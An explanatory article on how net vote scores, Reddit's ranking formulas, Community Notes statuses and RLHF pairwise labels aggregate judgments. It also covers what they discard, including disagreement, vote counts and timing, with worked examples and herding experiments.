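# What net vote scores hide, and what that means for training AI on human preferences

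## How votes and comparisons become scores

A net score is the number of upvotes an item on a website has received minus the number of downvotes. It is probably the most familiar way of turning a crowd's opinions into a single figure, and the discussion site Reddit has long relied on it. Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers add context to misleading posts, looks for notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. Companies that build AI chatbots ask people to choose between two answers, train a model to predict such choices, and then use that model's scores to train the chatbot. All these systems reduce many separate judgments to a much smaller summary, but they lose different information in doing so.

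### Votes on Reddit, ratings on X

Reddit consists of topical forums called subreddits, where users submit posts and comment on them. Each user gets one vote per post, up or down, and can change it later. According to *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site, a post with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes has a score of 8. Posts with high scores rise to the top of the page but sink as they age, so if two posts both have a score of 8, one from half an hour ago appears above one from an hour ago.

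*How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) explains that Reddit, by default, displays an item's score beside it, uses the score to order the page and counts it towards the author's reputation. A high score therefore brings an item more readers, some of whom vote.

Community Notes began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A contributor who finds a post misleading can write a short note with the missing context, usually with a link to a source, and other contributors rate the note, not the post, as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports that X requires contributors to have been active on the site for at least six months, have a verified phone number and have a clean record under its rules. A bridging algorithm, which is a scoring rule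 that rewards approval from people who usually disagree, gives each note one of three statuses (Helpful, Not Helpful or Needs More Ratings). Only Helpful notes appear to everyone under the post. AI systems now write many of the notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme's own AI writer produced 52% of the Helpful notes in June 2026, but contributors' ratings still decide which notes X shows.

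### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

Chatbot developers mostly want to know which of two answers a person prefers. The method that made this kind of data important is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is a separate model that has learned from human judgments to give a response a score. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe two stages, first the training of the reward model and then the training of the language model. Broken down further, the sequence runs like this:

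1. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, say two summaries of one article.
2. A person, often a paid crowdworker, reads both and picks one. The record of that choice is a pairwise label.
3. The developer gathers many such labels from many people and trains the reward model on them. Training adjusts the reward model so that the responses people picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. (The usual formula for linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model.)
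4. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely.

Step 4 requires no human judgment. The reward model can rate any text, including text that no rater ever saw, so a crowdworker who prefers a three-sentence summary to a full page may have a small effect on how the finished chatbot summarises everything else. An early project from 2019 had people choose from four responses at a time, and later work moved to two. Lambert and colleagues use the plain name "reward model" because they regard the model as a target for optimization and do not assume that it represents human values accurately.

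### Aggregation

Net scores, note statuses and reward models are all products of aggregation. An aggregation is a function that maps many judgments to one output. For Reddit, think of a single vote as a record with four entries: who voted, on what, when, and in which direction, with +1 for up and −1 for down. For one item with *u* upvotes and *d* downvotes, the net score adds up the directions and ignores the rest:

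*s* = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ = *u* − *d*

A score of 8 can come from 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes, from 8 upvotes and no downvotes, or from 508 and 500, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. The score also doesn't depend on who cast each vote or the order in which the votes came in.

The approval rate, *u* / (*u* + *d*), is the share of an item's votes that are upvotes, and it loses different information. It separates the 12–4 item (75%) from the 8–0 item (100%), but not from a 3–1 item (also 75%). When Reddit replaced the visible vote counts on posts with a "% like it" figure, one user complaint in The Daily Dot's *Why Reddit users hate the site's new voting system* was that a post with one upvote and a post with twenty would both show 100%.

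The choice of function can change the result as well as the amount of detail. Accounts of the Community Notes pilot differ on its rule. Mohammadi and colleagues write that the notes with the most helpful ratings won. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the people who built the system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall that a note needed 84% helpful ratings. If 200 of 300 raters found one note helpful and 21 of 25 found another helpful, the first would win on the count, but only the second would reach 84%. The builders eventually rejected plain counting, partly because it would be too easy to manipulate in a system with public code and data.

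A reward model is a less obvious case because training produces a scoring function, not one number for one item. But the model still gives each response to a prompt a single score, which depends on labels from many people whose reasons may have had little in common. If three people judge each pair of responses and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, a 3–0 result and a 2–1 result become the same training data.

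Aggregating votes is still useful, largely because it discards information. Someone who opens a thread with 900 comments wants them in some order and has no use for 900 separate lists of voters. Problems start when someone takes a score built for one purpose, such as sorting a page, and uses it for another that needs the discarded information.

### What a system records, releases and uses

Information can disappear when a system records judgments, when its owner releases data to outsiders, and when the owner shows a result to readers or trains a model on it. Some of these losses are easier to repair than others. Anyone with the full data can replace a poor display with a better one, but if the owner has withheld the data, only the owner can do so. Information that the system never recorded usually cannot be recovered.

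Reddit must first record individual votes in some form to limit each user to one vote per post, but a downvote doesn't include the voter's reason. The voter may have thought the comment was false, rude or off topic, or may just have disliked its conclusion. A pairwise label likewise shows only which option a rater chose, unless the developer also asks why or how strongly they preferred it.

Reddit releases far less voting data than it must hold. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) describes an archive that many researchers use. The paper lists one score for each comment, upvotes minus downvotes, and warns that Reddit "fuzzes" the true figure to hinder spam bots. The archive also has a yes-or-no field for controversy. According to *Anger Breeds Controversy* (2022), Reddit flags a comment as controversial when it has many upvotes and a very similar number of downvotes. Reddit releases slightly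 more about posts. *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) uses Reddit's own estimate of the percentage of a post's votes that are upvotes.

Reddit had serious reasons to stop showing separate totals for upvotes and downvotes. It had already been adding fake votes to those totals as a defence against spam. Chad Birch, a Reddit staff member quoted by the Daily Dot, said that as a side effect, posts near the top of the front page seemed to drift towards 55 percent approval, whatever voters really thought of them. The fake votes had therefore created part of the disagreement that the totals showed. Birch said that accurate totals would have made it trivial to work out many of the site's anti-cheating measures.

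A site with up-and-down voting does not have to make this choice. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) documents that Moltbook, a Reddit-like network for AI agents, reports each comment's upvotes, downvotes and score as separate fields. The paper also reproduces an archived Reddit record of a post about ten lightning pictures, where the only vote data is one number, 14.

At the other extreme, X publishes both the Community Notes algorithm and the data behind it, so outsiders can look up individual ratings. For example, Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) records that a participant identified by a 64-character pseudonym rated a particular note "somewhat helpful" on November 8, 2024, at 23:26:55 UTC. A net score leaves out these details about individual ratings.

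Yet X shows ordinary readers very little of this. The post that attracted the most notes in the programme's first four years was Donald Trump's mugshot post of August 2023. It drew 90 notes, and Mohammadi and colleagues found that none of them had reached Helpful status. Readers would have seen no note under it, just as they would under a post that no contributor had ever questioned. The status "Needs More Ratings" also combines two kinds of note. Miller and colleagues count that 54% of the notes in that category have fewer than ten ratings, in effect the minimum for becoming Helpful. The other 46% have enough ratings but still lack the agreement they need, so the label is a little misleading for some of them.

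A site can also change how it displays scores without changing how it records votes. Since 2013, Reddit has let subreddit moderators hide a comment's score for up to a day after it is posted, while the site continues to collect votes. In RLHF, the equivalent of the displayed score is the number the language model receives during training, and outsiders have had little chance to check how developers produce it. Lambert and colleagues wrote in 2023 that developers had historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously.

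### Disagreement and error

Raters may give different verdicts because they disagree or because some of them made a mistake. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to pay off a student loan early or invest the money. Answer A recommends paying off the loan and answer B recommends investing. One rater picks B because he mistakenly thinks A tells the user to empty her emergency savings. A actually warns against this, and he would change his label if he reread the sentence. Two other raters understand both answers and would still disagree after rereading them. One picks A because she puts a high value on being free of debt, and the other picks B because he would accept some risk for a better expected return.

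The labels alone do not reveal which of these has happened. Let *q* be the share of raters who would prefer A if they read both answers correctly, and let each rater misread with probability *e* and so pick the opposite answer. The expected share of labels in favour of A is then

*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*

A 70% share for A could mean that everyone would really prefer A but 30% misread, that 75% would prefer A and 10% misread, or that 70% prefer A and nobody misreads. Hiring more raters of the same kind would only measure the 70% more precisely. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs other evidence, such as a second reading by the same people, their reasons, or signs that the same raters split in the same way on other questions. That last check is possible only if the data record which rater gave each answer.

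Keeping only the majority's choice makes sense in the first case, because the minority labels are mistakes. In the last case, it discards the considered view of three people in ten.

It is not always clear whether a rating reflects a misreading or a difference in values. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research on Community Notes in which contributors' partisanship often predicted their judgments better than the content did. A rater who marks down an accurate note because a political opponent wrote it may have read it correctly, but it would be odd to treat that rating as a difference in values that a good score should preserve.

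Comparing net scores, Community Notes and pairwise labels therefore means asking whether a split among raters survives aggregation and whether anyone can later distinguish it from noise. It also means asking what happens to information about timing. On Reddit, later voters can often see how earlier ones have voted. Tausczik and Cupani give the example of an early reply that merely states an opinion and ends up with more upvotes than a later one that weighs pros and cons and cites sources. The final scores do not show how much of the gap came from the head start. In RLHF, time matters because human preferences keep changing, as Lambert and colleagues point out, while reinforcement learning developed around fixed rewards, where the same action in the same situation earns the same reward.

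## What subtracting downvotes from upvotes removes

Suppose three comments in a thread about closing a city street to cars each show a net score of 20. One corrects the date of the council meeting, one suggests a trial closure at weekends, and one wants the street closed for good. The comments received very different numbers of upvotes and downvotes. The last two columns of the table use formulas from Reddit's published code.

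| Comment | Upvotes | Downvotes | Net score | Approval rate | Wilson lower bound | Controversy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting date | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 0.92 | 1 |
| Weekend trial | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60% | 0.54 | 5 |
| Permanent closure | 520 | 500 | 20 | 51% | 0.49 | 51 |

Subtracting downvotes from upvotes discards both the number of votes and how they split. A site could restore both by showing the total number of votes *n* alongside a comment's score *s*. The comment has (*n* + *s*)/2 upvotes and (*n* − *s*)/2 downvotes.

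### Approval with an allowance for small samples

*A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) describes problems with sorting by either net score or approval rate. Sorting by net score places a comment with 4,500 upvotes and 4,000 downvotes above one with 400 upvotes and no downvotes. Sorting by approval rate would correct this, but comments with very few votes get either a perfect or a terrible rate, largely by luck, so a comment whose only vote is an upvote can rank above one that 390 out of 400 people liked.

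Reddit's "Best" sort for comments uses a compromise called the Wilson lower bound, after Edwin B. Wilson, who worked out the mathematics in 1927. It treats the votes so far as a sample from a larger group of possible voters and makes a cautious estimate of how many in that group would approve. Let *p* be the approval rate among the *n* votes cast, and let π be the unknown rate in the larger group. Samples of size *n* vary around π with a standard deviation of √(π(1 − π)/*n*). The lower bound is the value of π at which the observed *p* would lie exactly *z* standard deviations too high:

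*p* − π = *z* √(π(1 − π)/*n*)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in π, and its smaller root is the bound:

*w* = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

A larger *z* makes the estimate more cautious. In *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)*, amix (2016) rewrote the function from Reddit's source, with *z* = 1.281551565545. A comment with *n* upvotes and no downvotes scores *n*/(*n* + *z*²). One upvote gives 1/2.64, or about 0.38, and twenty upvotes give 20/21.64, or about 0.92.

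The bound clearly separates the three tied comments. It can also reverse the order of the net scores. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* quotes the cartoonist Randall Munroe, who introduced the sort on Reddit's blog. In his example, a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote might rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, even though their net scores are 9 and 20. With Reddit's constant, the bounds are 0.74 and 0.59. Munroe argued that mistakes would be short-lived, because a comment near the top soon collects more votes and the sort then corrects its position.

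Accounts differ on how cautious the sort is. Munroe wrote that it is wrong 5% of the time, but the constant in the code implies a higher error rate. *Reddit Ranking Algorithms in PHP* (Nolte, 2012) labels it "80% confidence". An 80% interval leaves 10% on each side, so the true rate should fall below the lower bound about one time in ten. That figure assumes that voters are independent draws from one population, which is doubtful on a site where people can see each other's votes.

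The bound is also a single number, so it hides information too. A comment with two upvotes and no downvotes gets 0.55, just above the weekend trial's 0.54. Someone who saw only the bound could not tell a comment with two votes from one with 40 downvotes. That matters little for sorting a page, where both probably belong in the middle, but it makes the bound a poor measure of disagreement.

### Sorting for disagreement

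Reddit has also offered a sort meant to bring disputed items to the top. In Nolte's version of the code, the controversy value is the total number of votes divided by the size of the net score:

*c* = (*u* + *d*) / max(|*u* − *d*|, 1)

The "max" stops the formula from dividing by zero when the votes are tied. Our three comments get 20/20 = 1, 100/20 = 5 and 1,020/20 = 51. Any item with votes on only one side gets 1, whether 3 people voted or 3,000.

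The formula correctly picks out the permanent closure comment, but it is crude when votes are nearly tied. A comment with 6 upvotes and 5 downvotes gets 11, more than double the value of the weekend trial, from only eleven votes. Even if three-quarters of all readers liked a comment, eleven random voters would split 6–5 or worse about one time in nine. Unlike the Wilson bound, the formula doesn't correct for small samples. Nolte copied it in 2012, and Reddit may well have changed it since.

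### Why Reddit stopped showing both counts

Reddit's "controversial" sort needed both upvote and downvote totals, and for years readers could see them too. An O'Reilly book described both as clearly displayed. The totals were less reliable than they looked because Reddit added fake votes to them, a practice known as fuzzing. Mills, who studied Reddit for a thesis, describes a Reddit employee pointing to fuzzing when a user wondered why a major news story about North and South Korea exchanging artillery fire had almost 5,000 downvotes.

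Reddit made random-looking changes to the displayed vote totals to hinder vote-bots, programs that imitate human voters to push a post up the page. It tried to detect and cancel the bots' votes without telling their owners. If the totals had been exact, an owner could have cast a vote with a bot, checked whether the count moved, and learned immediately whether Reddit had caught the bot. The owner could then have tried to work out how Reddit caught it and build a better one. The changes to the totals made that test much harder.

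Mills adds that the net score remained accurate. This was possible because a fake upvote and a fake downvote cancel out in the subtraction. Suppose Reddit had added 100 of each to the comment about the meeting date. The comment would have had 120 upvotes and 100 downvotes. Its score would still have been 20, but its approval rate would have dropped from 100% to 55%. Fuzzing could therefore distort the approval rate without affecting the ranking, which didn't use that rate.

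In 2014, Reddit replaced the upvote and downvote totals on posts with a percentage. It also removed the totals for comments, which had been visible only through a popular browser add-on, and put nothing in their place. The users quoted by The Daily Dot had relied on these totals. One ran a monthly flag-design contest that counted only upvotes. Another moderated a forum of about 100,000 subscribers and used the totals to spot spam.

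For posts, readers can approximately recover the upvote and downvote counts from the approval percentage (*p*) and the net score (*s*), since the total number of votes is *s*/(2*p* − 1). A post at +20 with 60% approval must have 20/0.2 = 100 votes. The Chrome Web Store page for *Reddit Votify* advertises an extension that did this kind of calculation and restored the counts to each subreddit's front page. The method is least precise near 50%, where people most want the counts. A displayed 51% could be anything from 50.5% to 51.5%, so a post at +20 might have fewer than 700 votes or as many as 2,000. At exactly 50% and a score of zero, the formula gives no answer.

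Reddit's own rules also distorted the scores. Robertson (2016), in *Reddit upvotes and downvotes are about to be less fictional*, reported that Reddit was dropping "outdated, unnecessary" rules that had masked posts' scores and was recalculating old scores, so many would rise. Reddit kept a small amount of fuzzing.

As of late 2026 the arrangement is much the same. The documentation for PRAW, a library for reading Reddit's data, lists a score and an upvote percentage for each post. For a comment, it lists only the score, which it misleadingly describes as the number of upvotes. Reddit now shows commenters the ratio of upvotes to downvotes and the number of views on their own comments, according to Engadget's *Reddit adds analytics and drafts for comments*, and Social Media Today reports that the views are broken down by location. The person who proposed the permanent closure could see that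 the votes had split almost evenly, while everyone else in the thread still saw +20.

Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements from March to November, lists no change to how votes appear. It includes a plan to end the remaining public access to Reddit's data interface in March 2027 and move apps onto the company's own platform, which may make it harder for outsiders to collect even the percentages. Inauthentic votes, the original problem, also continue. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that the site revokes close to two million of them a day.

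YouTube hid its dislike counts because some people were trying to drive up the dislikes on a creator's videos. In an experiment that kept the dislike button but hid the count, viewers were less likely to target a video in this way. Showing more information about votes may therefore change how people vote, because a published count can become a target.

### Separating approval from agreement

Showing exact totals of upvotes and downvotes would still leave out the reasons for the votes. LessWrong, a discussion site concerned with reasoning and AI, eventually addressed part of that problem, but its members first debated the simpler step of showing both totals. In *Proposal* (2012), witzvo, a new member, asked the site to show "3 points (+6,-3)" instead of "3 points" when votes were mixed. The proposal itself stood at +19, and witzvo could not tell whether that meant 119 for and 100 against,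 35 and 16, or 19 and none. This mattered because witzvo was deciding whether to write the software for the change, and 100 opponents would have been a good reason to stop.

Several members preferred not to see separate counts of upvotes and downvotes. One said downvotes are much more noticeable than upvotes, and that seeing three of them on a comment with ten upvotes would be irritating. Another expected separate counts to bring more complaints and more voting by faction, and argued that the replies already show whether a comment has divided people. Replies do show this in part, but they come from people who choose to write, who may be few and unusual. A third suggestion was to print the score with the number of votes, as in "5 points / 7 votes". Readers could then work out that there were six upvotes and one downvote, but the downvote would be less prominent.

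Ten years later LessWrong introduced a separate vote for agreement. david_reinstein (2022), in *"Two-factor" voting ("two dimensional": karma, agreement) for EA forum?*, quotes the site's announcement, which explains that the usual vote, called karma, stays on the left of each comment, while a second vote on the right records how far the voter agrees or disagrees with the content. david_reinstein recommended the same system for the Effective Altruism Forum, to separate liking a contribution from accepting its claim, but noted that early reviews were mixed, with visual confusion among the complaints.

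In a hypothetical example, forty people read a comment. Twenty think it is well argued and agree with it, ten think it is well argued but disagree, and ten think it is badly argued and disagree. With one vote each, the comment ends at +20 if the middle ten vote on quality and at 0 if they vote on the conclusion. With two votes each, it can show +20 for approval and 0 for agreement, which describes what the forty people thought much better than a single score does.

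LessWrong's second vote removed the ambiguity about what people meant, but the scores still don't show how people split, because each is a net score. An agreement score of 0 could mean that 20 people agreed and 20 disagreed, or that nobody voted on agreement.

### When a net score is good enough for ranking

A defender of the net score could accept all of this and reply that its job is to sort a page. For that purpose, a score only has to put things in a sensible order. Whether it does depends on three quantities. If *E* people see an item, a share *r* of them vote, and a share *p* of those voters approve, then

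net score = *E* × *r* × (2*p* − 1)

When items have similar exposure and similar shares of readers vote on them, the first two terms hardly vary, and sorting by net score gives the same order as sorting by approval. For example, three comments with 100 votes each, split 90–10, 70–30 and 55–45, score 80, 40 and 10. Net score is also useful when nearly all votes on every item are upvotes. It is then roughly the number of people who voted, which is a fair measure of interest among items with similar exposure. It may even be a better measure than approval, which would be close to 100% for every item.

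Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, made a defence along these lines when it considered Reddit's sort. Questions there rarely had more than 30 answers, and users could cast at most 30 votes a day. Users also lost some reputation when they cast a downvote, so downvotes were probably much rarer than on Reddit. Stack Overflow also worried that readers would be confused to see an answer with a lower score above one with a higher score. A short list does make it more likely that answers get similar exposure, since a reader can look at all of them. The point about downvotes is weaker, because the penalty reduces the disagreement that the site records, and people who think an answer is wrong may keep quiet.

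Codidact, another question-and-answer site, made the opposite choice. Its *Answer scoring and ordering* gives a modified Wilson formula, (*u* + *z*²/2)/(*u* + *d* + *z*²), and explains that an answer with seven upvotes and no downvotes appears above one with nine upvotes and two downvotes. Both have a net score of 7. The formula gives the midpoint of Wilson's range instead of its lower end, and it ranks the answer with no downvotes first whatever value of *z* the site uses.

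Posts across Reddit do not generally get similar exposure. Mills obtained the site's internal voting records for March 2009, which had no fuzzing and covered 352,902 posts and about 3.4 million votes. Nearly half of the posts had only the one vote that the site adds automatically, while 7.8% of posts received 80% of all votes. Mills thought many of the ignored posts had probably gone unseen, rather than been seen and passed over. If so, a low score often meant that few readers had seen the post.

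Disagreement makes the effect of exposure worse. The comment with 4,500 upvotes and 4,000 downvotes beats the one with 400 and 0 because it had 21 times as many voters, so even its narrow margin of 500 is larger than the other comment's total vote. Reddit's developers evidently saw ranking comments and ranking posts as different jobs. mitodl's *Sorting*, a developers' guide to the code, lists the confidence formula for comments, while the "hot" ranking of posts uses upvotes minus downvotes and the age of the post. Mills points out that under the "hot" formula, a post with 100 upvotes and 90 downvotes ranks level with one of the same age with 10 and 0.

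The Wilson bound is not the right way to order every page. A comment with 900 upvotes and 100 downvotes has a bound of 0.89, so it ranks below the meeting-date comment, which has 20 upvotes. That order may suit a reader who wants the comment least likely to disappoint, but an editor choosing one comment to print for a large audience would have good reason to prefer the one that 900 people liked. The net score is reasonable for the editor's purpose as long as opposition is light and the comments have had comparable audiences. It is a poor measure of whether people agree, and changing the sort order will not fix that.

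Showing both counts would at least reveal which of the three comments about the street divided readers, but not who was on each side. The 40 people who voted against a weekend trial might all live on the street, downvote everything that writer posts, or have nothing in common. They might also belong to one bloc and the 60 supporters to another. The totals are 60 and 40 in every case. Telling these cases apart requires a record of how the same people voted on other comments, which the two totals don't include.

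## How the timing of votes shapes a score

Vote totals also leave out when people voted, and timing can change the totals. The 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes on the comment proposing a weekend trial don't show whether it was the first reply in its thread or the fiftieth. An early reply spends longer on the page, so more people can vote on it. If it gets votes before other replies are posted, it moves up the page and more of the later readers see it. Those readers can also see its score, which may affect how they vote.

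A final score combines all three effects. In the formula net score = *E* × *r* × (2*p* − 1), the first two increase exposure, *E*. The third, herding, changes the share of readers who vote, *r*, or the share of voters who approve, *p*.

### How Reddit's "hot" ranking treats age

A ranking by score alone favours old posts. According to mbillard, in *An introduction to ranking algorithms seen on social news aggregators*, such a list stops changing after a few days, because posts with an early lead keep it. Reddit's "hot" ranking gives newer posts a bonus. Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, sets out the version that followed a change to the code in 2014:

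*h* = sign(*s*) × log₁₀(max(|*s*|, 1)) + *t*/45,000

Here *s* is the net score and *t* is the number of seconds between a fixed moment in December 2005 and the submission of the post. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the base-10 logarithm of the size of *s*, so that a score of 10 gives 1, a score of 100 gives 2 and a score of 1,000 gives 3. If *s* is negative, put a minus sign in front. (The "max" avoids taking the logarithm of zero.)
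2. Divide *t* by 45,000 seconds, which is 12.5 hours. A post submitted 12.5 hours after another gets exactly one more point.
3. Add the two numbers and sort the posts from highest to lowest.

Each point on the logarithmic scale represents a tenfold increase in net score, so a post needs ten times the net score of one that is 12.5 hours newer to rank level with it. Suppose one post goes up at 8:00 a.m. and another at 8:30 p.m. By 10:00 p.m., the morning post has a score of 300 and the evening post has 40. Their logarithms are 2.48 and 1.60, but the evening post gets an extra point for being newer, so it ranks higher with 2.60. The two posts would have tied if the evening post had a score of 30.

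The logarithm also gives the first few votes much more weight than later ones. The first upvote after the automatic one doubles a post's score and adds 0.30 to *h*, the same increase the post would get from being submitted three and three-quarter hours later. For a post that already has a score of 100, one more upvote is equivalent to being submitted about three minutes later.

Miller tried to derive the formula from a simple model of readers. A reader gains one unit from a new post she likes, loses one from a new post she dislikes, and gets nothing from a post she has already seen. If readers reload the page at random moments at an average rate λ, the chance that one of them has not yet seen a post of age *a* is e^(−λ*a*). With the votes as a guide to whether she will like it, the expected value of showing her the post is

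(*u* − *d*)/(*u* + *d* + 2) × e^(−λ*a*)

For posts with positive scores, Reddit's ranking matches this one if visitors load the page every 5.43 hours, except that Reddit doesn't divide by the number of votes. On this reading, the time term keeps the page fresh for people who come back. It doesn't correct a post's score for how many people have seen it, and the score shown beside the post still grows as more people see it.

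The "Best" sort for comments has no time term. Lemmy's *Trending / Hot / Best Sorting algorithm*, the documentation for forum software similar to Reddit, calls the sort inadequate because it lets early comments collect the upvotes while newer ones stay at the bottom, where nobody sees them. Munroe's argument that the sort soon corrects its mistakes holds for an overrated comment near the top, but an underrated one near the bottom has few readers to upvote it.

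### How much position matters

For *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger had 309 Reddit users install a browser extension that logged their clicks, page loads and votes for a year. These users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post on a page as with the tenth. Some of the top posts were presumably also better, in which case that gap overstates the effect of position.

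To separate the two, Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, showed paid online workers a list of 100 science stories and asked them to vote for the interesting ones. In one version, every worker saw the stories in a new random order and without vote counts. The researchers treated the chance of a vote as the product of two numbers:

chance of a vote = appeal of the story × visibility of its position

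Each story appeared in many positions, so its appeal could be estimated separately from the effect of its position. A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one in the middle, and the most appealing story was about five times as appealing as the least. The least appealing story could therefore get about as many votes at the top as the most appealing one would get in the middle.

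More recent evidence comes from r/popular, a feed that collects trending posts from across Reddit. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes for 11 months and analysed a sample of 10,000. The study compared posts that had just moved up with similar posts that had not. Moving up by at least one rank increased the rate of new comments by about 8%, and moving up by at least five increased it by about 10%. The rate fell sharply below rank 80. Attention also affected rank. Posts with more than 11 comments in the previous ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of moving up by the next snapshot.

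These effects look small, but each covers only a couple of minutes, and an average post spent six hours in the top 100. The outcome was comments, not votes. The researchers could match posts only on what they had measured, so they don't claim true causality. They also think the feed now accounts for recent comments and some measures of quality, so the published "hot" formula is probably only part of how Reddit ranks these posts.

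### Experiments with a single vote

Herding is harder to detect, because a comment with a good early score may just be a good comment. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment that addressed this problem by assigning early votes at random. Over five months, the researchers gave each of 101,281 new comments on an unnamed news-sharing site similar to Reddit an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or no vote. The encyclopedia article *Social influence bias* lists 4,049 comments that received the upvote and 1,942 that received the downvote, in proportion to the site's usual mix of votes.

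The artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect on ratings. They drew some further downvotes, but also extra upvotes from people who seem to have thought the low score unfair, and Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the two reactions cancelled out. Viewers did not correct the artificial upvotes in the same way, since they downvoted those comments about as often as untreated ones, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Meta*, a post about LessWrong's own voting system.

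The effect also varied by topic. *Views you can use?* (Dizikes, 2013) reports positive herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Levels of disagreement can't easily explain the difference between politics and economics, since people argue plenty about both. Both kinds of artificial vote led more people to vote, and Taylor found little evidence that they attracted different kinds of voters. Some of the effect was a change in opinion, so herding altered both *r* and *p*.

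*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a similar experiment on Reddit. From September 2013 to January 2014, a program picked the newest post every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the score, and the researchers removed their own vote. Across 93,019 posts, one upvote raised the final score by 11.02% on average and one downvote lowered it by 5.15%. Posts with the extra upvote were 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. Most posts still ended with a score of 2 or less, so the averages mainly reflect a small number of posts that became popular.

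A parallel experiment on comments had different results. A single downvote cut the final score by 37.4% on average, while an upvote did not significantly increase the average final score. Timing mattered more here, and votes cast half an hour or an hour after the comment appeared had weaker effects. Glenski and Weninger suspect that Reddit's display is partly responsible, since it shows only the top 200 comments by default and one downvote may push a comment out of sight in a long thread.

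The two experiments found different effects for downvotes, but they measured slightly different things. According to Glenski and Weninger, the site in the earlier study sorted comments by time, so an extra vote changed a comment's displayed score but not its position, whereas on Reddit it changed both. Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the gain for posts to greater visibility, so their 11% combines the effects of position and herding.

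Reddit's code may also have contributed to the downvote result. The older "hot" formula, which mbillard reproduces, multiplied the time term by the sign of the score. If a new post's first vote was a downvote, its score went from 1 to 0 and its ranking value fell from about 5,500 to zero, below every post with a positive score. Reddit changed this on January 12, 2014, less than three weeks before the experiment ended. Under the later formula, posts of the same age with scores of 1, 0 and −1 rank equally. A repeat of the experiment might therefore find that an early downvote has a weaker effect.

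### Equally liked comments with different scores

A short simulation shows how position and herding affect a score. A page has two comments, A and B, and twelve people read it in turn. Nine of them like both comments, and three dislike both. The page puts the comment with the higher score on top, starting with A. Everyone votes on the top comment, but only every third reader scrolls down and votes on the other one.

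| Reader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of both comments | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | + | + | − | + | + |
| Score of A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Score of B | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Score of A with herding | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

A ends with a score of 6 and B with 2, although every reader liked them equally. If B had started at the top of the page, the same readers would have reversed the scores. Both comments have an approval rate of 75%, so in this case using the approval rate removes the effect of position.

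The last row adds the rule that readers who dislike a comment don't vote if its score is already 3 or more. Readers 7 and 10 now don't vote on A, which ends on 8 with 90% approval. B never reaches 3, so it stays at 2 with 75% approval. An approval rate can therefore correct for unequal exposure but not for herding, because it also leaves out the downvotes that were never cast.

More votes do not always fix the problem. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, model people who rate an item from 0 to 1 after seeing the average so far, *x*. Someone whose own opinion is *o* gives the rating

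λ*x* + (1 − λ)*o*

where λ is how strongly the average influences that person. If λ has nothing to do with people's opinions, early accidents wash out and the average settles at the true mean. If critics are easier to influence than fans, it settles too high. Suppose half the raters would give 1 and ignore the average, while the other half would give 0 but move halfway towards it. The true mean is 0.5, but the average settles where *x* = (1 + *x*/2)/2, which is about 0.67.

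The order in which people rate an item can permanently affect its score if their susceptibility also depends on the average they see. Kontalexi and colleagues simulated the same 10,000 raters, with polarised opinions, arriving in different orders. The average settled near one of two distant values, and a few early raters could decide which. This result is theoretical, and Muchnik and colleagues found that people corrected unfair downvotes, which suggests that real voters sometimes resist a bad start. Still, the scores of contested items may depend most on who rates them first.

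### One total with two histories

Different voting histories can also produce the same score. The weekend trial's votes might have come in at a steady rate, with 15 upvotes and 10 downvotes in every 25. Or the first 50 votes might have split 48–2 and the next 50 split 12–38. Halfway through, the comment would have stood at +10 in the first case and +46 in the second. Both end at +20 with 60% approval, so they would look identical even on a site that showed upvotes and downvotes separately.

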